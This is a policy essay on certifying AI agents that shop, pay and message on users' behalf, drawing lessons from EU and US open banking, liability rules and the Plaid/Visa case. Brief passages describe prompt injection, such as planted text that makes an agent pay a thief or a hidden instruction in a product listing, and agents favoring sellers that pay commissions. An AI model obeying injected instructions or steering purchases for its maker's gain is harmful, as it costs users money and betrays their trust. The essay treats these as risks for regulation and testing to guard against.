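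This objection is stronger against some duties than others. A retailer and an agent's maker can both log that the agent ordered a $39 cartridge at 3 a.m. and compare their logs, but neither log shows whether the agent chose it because of a commission. Goodman thinks it may be hard to tell favoritism from an honest mistake about what the user wanted. Statistics could help a regulator tell them apart. If an agent picked sellers that paid its maker in 90% of 1,000 purchases, but those sellers had the best offer in only 50%, the maker would need to explain the gap.

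Goodman also worries about the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. An agency that keeps the register of permitted agents can cut a company off from every large platform at once, and a president could now pressure it to do so. Moving the technical evaluation to outside certifiers would help only partly, because the FTC would still decide which certifiers to recognize and which makers to remove from the register.

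### How regulators vet companies that connect to banks

The EU has used a form of certified access in banking since 2018. For a license to initiate payments, a company must submit its business plan and security arrangements, hold at least €50,000 in capital and carry insurance against claims. A company that only reads account data goes through a lighter registration but also needs insurance.

The company then gets a digital certificate from an approved issuer. The certificate shows who the company is, which regulator licensed it and whether it may read accounts, start payments or both. The company presents it when connecting to a bank, which can check it automatically instead of investigating the company itself. A retailer could check an agent maker's registration in the same way. But a certificate can remain in use after the regulator withdraws the license, so the retailer would also need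 an up-to-date register.

In the EU, vetting third-party companies worked much better than getting banks to build good interfaces for them. Warner's draft would let platforms demand their own security audits, which EU banks can't demand from licensed companies.

The American open banking rule of October 2024, which has never taken effect, relied much more on promises. An app did not need a license, but it had to certify to the customer in writing that it would follow the rule's limits on collecting and using data, including bans on selling the data or using it for targeted advertising. It also had to follow federal standards for protecting financial information. A bank could refuse an app that showed no evidence of adequate security, but it had to base refusals on a specific risk and treat apps consistently.

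The June draft is closer to the American rule than to the European one, because a company can begin by vouching for itself. This is reasonable for an agent that compares prices, but it seems too lenient for one that can move money or read years of private messages. Zhang and Xu would make the standard stricter for agents that act than for those that only look things up, and stricter still for actions that are hard to reverse. The draft allows for this, since the FTC may write special terms for settings where privacy, financial security or personal safety is at stake.

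### Who pays for an agent's mistake

When someone takes money from a customer's bank account without authorization, EU law requires the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if the payment went through an outside company. If the outside company was responsible, it must then compensate the bank, and it has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated and that its own systems worked. The insurance requirement makes it more likely that the company can pay.

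The bank can delay the refund if it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. Customers may have to cover up to €50 of the loss when a thief uses a lost or stolen card or login, and all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

This system is attractive for AI agents because the customer doesn't have to find out whether the bank, the agent's maker or the company behind the AI model caused the loss. But it covers only unauthorized payments, so the protection is weakest for agents with the broadest permissions. Suppose planted text leads an agent to send €400 to a thief. If the customer had approved only a €34 payment to a retailer, the transfer was unauthorized and the bank must refund it. If the customer had given the agent standing permission to pay anyone up to €500, the bank could argue that the customer had authorized the payment.

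American law may protect customers less. If a customer gives someone a means of access to an account, federal rules on electronic transfers generally don't treat that person's transfers as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unsettled how this applies when a customer gives an AI agent a password.

Warner's bill doesn't allocate these losses. It also doesn't settle when an agent's purchase legally binds the user, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The June draft would create a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' mistakes and misuse, but the group would look at harm to businesses and the government. The FTC could remove a maker from the register for a pattern of violations, but removal wouldn't refund the user's $400.

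Zhang and Xu would place each loss on whoever was best able to prevent it. The agent's maker would pay when an agent went beyond its instructions, and users would pay if they knowingly overrode a required warning. A platform would be liable for careless security on its own interface, and a certifier would be liable for a grossly negligent review.

These principles are hard to apply in some cases, such as when a seller hides an instruction in a product listing and the agent obeys it. The maker could have built a more resistant agent and the retailer could have removed the listing, but the user could not have done either. The European approach suggests a workable rule, under which the retailer refunds the user immediately and then splits the cost with the maker.

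Such a rule would not necessarily ruin a small company. The hypothetical startup has 10,000 users who each place two $34 orders a month. If one order in 1,000 went wrong and the startup refunded the full price, it would pay $680 a month, or about 7 cents per user. If the agent mistakenly bought a $400 printer each time, the startup would pay $8,000 a month. Insurance for agents that make payments or send messages would cost more, since the losses could be far larger.

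### Testing software that keeps changing

An agent's maker can replace the underlying model the day after a certifier tests the agent. The June draft requires certification bodies to reassess agents periodically but doesn't require a new test when the model changes.

One answer is to certify the company as well as the software. The EU licenses payment companies without approving each update to their apps, and expects them to manage risks and report serious incidents. An agent maker could likewise show that it tests every new model before release, can return to the old one and can switch its agent off quickly. A certifier could add an automated test, such as 1,000 orders in an imitation shop containing instructions planted to mislead the agent, and rerun it after every major change. This would catch many faults cheaply but miss attacks that nobody had thought to include.

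Zhang and Xu accept that certifiers will make mistakes. They suggest monitoring and suspension for unsafe agents that pass, and appeals and retesting for good agents that fail. In an emergency, a platform could suspend an agent immediately, but only for a limited time and with its technical reasons logged. That seems a fair compromise, because a retailer under attack can't wait for a hearing before it acts.

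Self-attestation leaves a gap at the beginning, because under the June draft an agent could apparently operate for up to six months before anyone evaluated its maker's claims. The penalties would deter a large company from lying, since the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation and Muse has more than 10 million users. But they would do little to deter a fraudulent company abroad with no assets in the United States. Requiring a quick identity check and a bond before an agent could spend money would close much of the gap.

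### Who certifies, and at what cost

Certification also needs someone to run the tests honestly. Platforms know their own systems best, but a platform that has its own agent could write a test that rival agents fail. A government agency has no competing product but may be slow to keep up with new models. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public supervision, at least where the platform competes with the agents it admits.

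Independent auditors have conflicts of interest too, because agent makers would probably pay for their own certification. A certifier that fails too many customers may lose them to a more lenient one. The June draft bars the FTC from recognizing a certifier that a single platform or agent maker owns, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a certifier could get 40% of its revenue from Meta and 40% from OpenAI and still qualify. It would be better to limit the combined share of revenue that comes from the largest companies. Having the FTC assign certifiers to agent makers would also be an improvement, because it would remove much of the reward for leniency.

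Large agent makers might not want a lenient standard. Suppose certification costs $200,000 a year. A startup with 10,000 users would pay $20 per user, while Meta would pay 2 cents for each person who has set up Muse. An expensive standard would protect Meta from small competitors almost as well as a ban. A certification scheme could keep the cost down by charging makers according to their size, publishing the tests in advance and requiring less of agents that do only simple tasks.

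The draft would also burden people who run agents for themselves, because it counts them as providers. Someone with an open-source agent on a laptop would have to register with the FTC before using the retailer's interface to buy one cartridge, and few people would bother. An exemption for small-scale personal use, with a low spending limit, would make more sense.

### Agents that avoid the official interface

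Someone who doesn't want to register can have an agent order the cartridge through an ordinary browser. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The bill is written as if agents will connect through a separate channel, where platforms can identify them and cut them off.

This is a serious omission, because Perplexity's Comet already works through the browser and the Ninth Circuit has ruled that Perplexity probably isn't breaking the hacking law. A maker could decide that the browser is the better route, since the maker would avoid registration and probably the duty of loyalty, and could still earn commissions. The most careful makers would then have the highest costs.

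A retailer could still block browser agents, and a good official interface would strengthen its case for doing so. Customers lose little from the block if any qualified agent can place the same order through the interface, but they lose the only route that works if the interface is slow or leaves out past purchases. Congress could therefore let platforms block unregistered browser agents only while their official interfaces work as well as the access they give their own agents.

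Even then, retailers would fail to detect some agents that run on customers' own computers, so the scheme would depend partly on making registration worthwhile, through faster orders, fewer CAPTCHAs and a refund when something goes wrong.

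## Where the comparison with banks fails

The EU's licensing of payment companies is a useful model for certifying agents, but an account at a shop or on a messaging service differs from a bank account. Most of the differences make platforms harder to open than banks were, though some favor agents.

### Standard records and varied tasks

Almost every bank can describe a transaction with a date, an amount, a payee and a balance, which made it practical for the UK to give nine banks one API standard. Orders for a printer cartridge vary more between retailers. One sells it in packs of two, another offers a subscription, and a third sends a similar model if the right one is out of stock. Messaging services involve a different set of actions, such as sending, editing and deleting messages and admitting people to groups. Platforms also change their features often, so a legal standard that described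 every action would soon be out of date.

This weakens the case for a mandated interface, but less than it would have ten years ago, because AI models can now do much of the translation between interfaces. Marro and Torr warn that a model can match the wrong fields or leave one out without anyone noticing, so a user who wanted one cartridge might get a pack of two. They suggest that websites label buttons and forms for agents. The label on an order button, for example, could give the API call that places the order and list the details the call needs.

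A law could leave product details to the model and standardize only what hardly varies between shops: who the agent is, who sent it, how much it may spend and how the user can stop it. Those are also the parts that matter most for safety.

### From reading to acting

American open banking has mostly let apps read accounts, so it is a poor guide to how safe agents will be. A budgeting app that misreads a transaction shows the customer a wrong total, but a shopping agent that misreads a listing may buy the wrong $400 printer. Europe's experience is a better guide because PSD2 covered payments as well as account data from the start.

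Payments are unusually easy to limit because a bank can cap the amount. Many other actions an agent might take have no amount to cap, such as messaging the user's employer, posting a harsh restaurant review or cancelling a phone contract. A platform could limit the number of messages an agent sends, but a single message may be enough to cause harm. Asking the user to approve each such action is probably the best available safeguard.

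An agent's mistakes are easier to limit or undo in shopping than in banking or messaging, because the retailer can cap what the agent spends and the customer can usually return an unwanted item. In this respect, shops could admit agents more safely than the comparison with banks suggests.

### Who supervises the companies

Governments supervise banks closely because one bank's failure can spread to others, and they insure customers' deposits. This risk and the insurance give governments a reason to impose duties on banks that they don't impose on retailers. A retailer can fairly object that it has never had such protection. A duty to admit agents therefore needs another justification, such as the retailer's market power or its customers' dependence on their accounts.

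Most agent makers have no financial supervisor. Nolan (2026) points out in *AI's Back Door to Finance* that licensed financial technology companies must meet strict security requirements that may not apply to AI companies moving into similar services. A platform that had to admit an unsupervised company would have more reason for caution than a European bank has with a licensed one. This supports certifying agents before they can spend money.

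The gap may narrow in finance. European regulators have signaled that the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs how financial companies manage technology risks, could apply to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). They are concerned that banks increasingly depend on these companies. But supervision of an AI company as a supplier to banks wouldn't necessarily cover the agent it offers to shoppers.

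### Attention and inertia

A bank shows its customers few ads when they log in, so it loses little when an app reads their balance instead. Many platforms earn their money from what people see while they browse, so they have a stronger motive than banks to keep agents out, and to obstruct them if the law lets them in.

Banks also profit from customers who don't get around to moving their money, and budgeting apps barely threatened that profit. Birch's *Call my agentic AI* describes a period of high interest rates when the average American savings account paid 0.53% and better ones paid more than 5%. On savings of $10,000, the difference is about $450 a year. An app can show customers that they are losing this money, but most will still put off opening a new account. An agent could open the account and transfer the savings the same day.

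Banks may resist agents more than they resisted budgeting apps. They would also have a more respectable objection than lost profit, because banks could run short of cash if millions of agents moved savings out of them and into the same high-interest account in one afternoon. Retailers don't face this risk when customers leave, since they lose orders but have no deposits to pay out.

### The web page as a second entrance

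AI agents handle web pages built for people far better than the old scrapers did, and they can access retail accounts more easily than bank accounts. Many banks ask for a code or a fingerprint at login, but a retailer may keep a customer signed in for months because each extra login step reduces sales.

Platforms still have defenses against agents. Marro and Torr describe AI Labyrinth, a Cloudflare tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense to waste their resources. They also concede that a small change to a page can break an agent's work in ways that are hard to see. A retailer could make such changes every week to disrupt agents, but it would risk confusing its human customers.

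Agent makers have some bargaining power if their agents can place orders through a retailer's website. A retailer that refuses to build an API then loses the chance to identify the agent and enforce a spending limit. American banks faced much the same choice with scrapers and eventually agreed to give access through tokens, although no law forced them to. Some platforms may do the same for large agent makers. A startup that can't afford a lawsuit or a long technical contest would have much less bargaining power.

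### How Plaid came to stand in the middle

Opening access can also move power from an account's owner to the company that connects to it. In banking, for example, Plaid served more than 2,600 apps, including 80% of the largest ones, and had connections to about 11,000 financial institutions and 200 million accounts, according to *United States of America v. Visa Inc. and Plaid Inc*, a complaint the US Department of Justice filed in November 2020.

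An app maker could hardly build 11,000 connections itself, so it paid Plaid. Once it had written its software around Plaid's, switching to another aggregator was expensive. A Visa executive called Plaid's position a "network moat". The market has stayed concentrated. In 2025, Plaid and three other companies made nearly all the app requests that JPMorgan received.

Visa handled about 70% of online debit payments in the United States, and Plaid was planning a cheaper way to pay directly from a bank account. According to the complaint, a $60 purchase cost about 39 cents to process through Visa but could cost as little as 2 cents over the banks' own transfer network. In January 2020 Visa agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion, more than 50 times Plaid's annual revenue. Visa's chief executive had described the purchase as an "insurance policy" for the debit business.

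The US Department of Justice sued to stop the deal, and the companies abandoned it in January 2021, before the trial due to start that June (*Visa and Plaid Abandon Merger After Antitrust Division's Suit to Block*). No court ruled on the allegations, and a complaint presents only one side. But Visa's own documents are good evidence of what Visa feared. They show that Plaid could challenge a much larger company because it already connected so many accounts. They also show that an owner of Plaid would have a "front row seat" to watch which apps were growing, and could then buy or hinder the ones that threatened it.

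A dominant company can neutralize a challenger without buying it. The US Department of Justice sued Visa again in 2024, this time for monopolizing debit payments, and alleged that Visa paid potential competitors to become partners instead of developing rival products (*Justice Department Sues Visa for Monopolizing Debit Markets*). A settlement between a retailer and an agent maker could have a similar effect. If Meta agreed that Muse would show Amazon's sponsored products first, the block would end, but much of the competition that Muse might have brought would be lost.

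### AI companies as the new gatekeepers

The maker of a popular agent could become more powerful than an aggregator. Plaid connects an app to whichever bank the customer already uses, while an agent may choose which shop the customer buys from. If Muse placed a fifth of all cartridge orders, most sellers would need to appear in its results, and Meta could raise the fee it plans to charge them. Marro and Torr expect that agent companies will gain this kind of leverage over the services their agents use if they grow large enough.

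The parallel with Plaid is imperfect because Plaid's lead rested on thousands of connections that were slow to build. AI makes connections easier to build, and a shopper can try two agents at once more easily than an app maker can run on two aggregators. But switching agents has its own difficulties. A user who has spent a year teaching Muse which printer they own, what they like to spend and which sellers they distrust would have to start again with a new agent. Meta can also promote Muse to the enormous audience of its other apps, which no startup can match.

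Forcing platforms to admit agents could replace a few powerful shops with a few powerful assistants. India's payment network, which two apps dominate despite open access, suggests that this worry is reasonable. Users could switch assistants more easily if they could take an agent's memory and permissions to a competitor. Marro and Torr also want agents to record which services they compared and why they chose one, and they consider open-source agents the best defense against control by a few companies.

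### What technology companies owe the banks

Banks have complained for years that open banking works in one direction. They must give customers' data to Google or Meta when customers ask, while Google and Meta have no matching duty to share their users' data with banks. Birch, who writes about digital finance, thinks British banks are right to object. In 2016 he asked why a rule that applied to banks shouldn't also apply to Facebook.

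The banks' complaint is partly out of date in the EU. With a customer's permission, a bank could use the Digital Markets Act's right of data access to obtain the customer's Amazon order history. The complaint is stronger in the UK and the United States, and against AI companies that the EU hasn't designated as gatekeepers. *Should open finance exclude gatekeepers in the EU* (Arnal and Andersson) lists seven gatekeepers, including Google and Meta but not OpenAI.

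The dispute helped stall the Financial Data Access Regulation (FiDA), which the European Commission proposed in June 2023 to extend open banking to loans, savings, investments, pensions and some insurance. Unlike PSD2, it would have let the companies holding the data charge reasonable compensation. It would also have created a license for companies that only use financial data, with requirements for security, governance and either insurance or €50,000 in capital.

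EU governments at first wanted to admit gatekeepers under strict supervision, as IEU Monitoring (2024) reported. In May 2025 the Commission suggested denying them the new license and prohibiting them from combining financial data with their other data. The European Commission's discussion paper *Options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026) reports that by April 2026 many governments supported this plan, while many others wanted to exclude even gatekeepers that already had a financial license.

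On November 4, 2026, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the whole proposal within six months. According to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen* (2026), the Commission said that no negotiations with Parliament had taken place since June 2025 and that it saw no majority among the governments. PSD2's rules on payment accounts still apply, so an agent can read a European's checking account through a licensed company, but there is no equivalent right of access to pension data.

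German cooperative banks welcomed the decision to withdraw FiDA. Their association said that FiDA would have given large foreign technology companies access to European financial data (IT Finanzmagazin, *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen*, 2026). Nolan expects the withdrawal to help those same companies, because they can negotiate private access while a small European company may struggle to get any. His argument is more persuasive, since lawmakers could have kept the access right and excluded gatekeepers from it.

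The EU's Data Act, which covers data from connected products such as cars, already bars gatekeepers from using the customer's legal right to obtain the data, though they can still make a voluntary deal with the company that holds them. Smaller companies can use the right but still have to negotiate terms with that company. The exclusion disadvantages customers who would prefer a gatekeeper's product. Arnal and Andersson also argue that a blanket exclusion would shield banks from some of their most capable competitors, and they favor tighter supervision instead. Kay Jebelli of the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress made the same point in *EU banking data rules set to exclude big tech* (Shea, 2025), calling big banks "the current gatekeepers here".

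### Should agent makers have to give access in return?

Australia chose to require reciprocity rather than exclude organizations. Under its Consumer Data Right, as Birch describes it, organizations that take banking data must share their own data. Under an equivalent rule for agents, Meta could send Muse into Amazon's store only if it let outside agents into WhatsApp and Facebook.

Reciprocity is appealing because Meta would have to follow the rule it wants for Amazon, and an AI company that grew large through open access couldn't then close its own product to everyone else. Reciprocity might also soften opposition from platforms, because each would benefit from the rule as well as being restricted by it.

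However, it is the user who gives an agent permission to act. An Amazon customer who wants Muse to order a cartridge has no say in how Meta runs WhatsApp, so it is unfair to refuse the order because Meta refuses access to someone else. Companies could also use a reciprocal duty to demand data. Amazon might ask Meta what Muse's users had looked for in other shops, which would reveal far more about them than a cartridge order requires. A startup with 10,000 users has little to offer in return, but would still have to pay to build an interface.

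A better rule would make every very large company, including the makers of the biggest agents, owe the same duty to users instead of competitors. Warner's draft bill comes close to this by covering AI services as well as shops and social networks. Under such a rule, Meta would have to let people use outside agents on its platforms and move Muse's memory elsewhere, whether or not Amazon had given Muse access.
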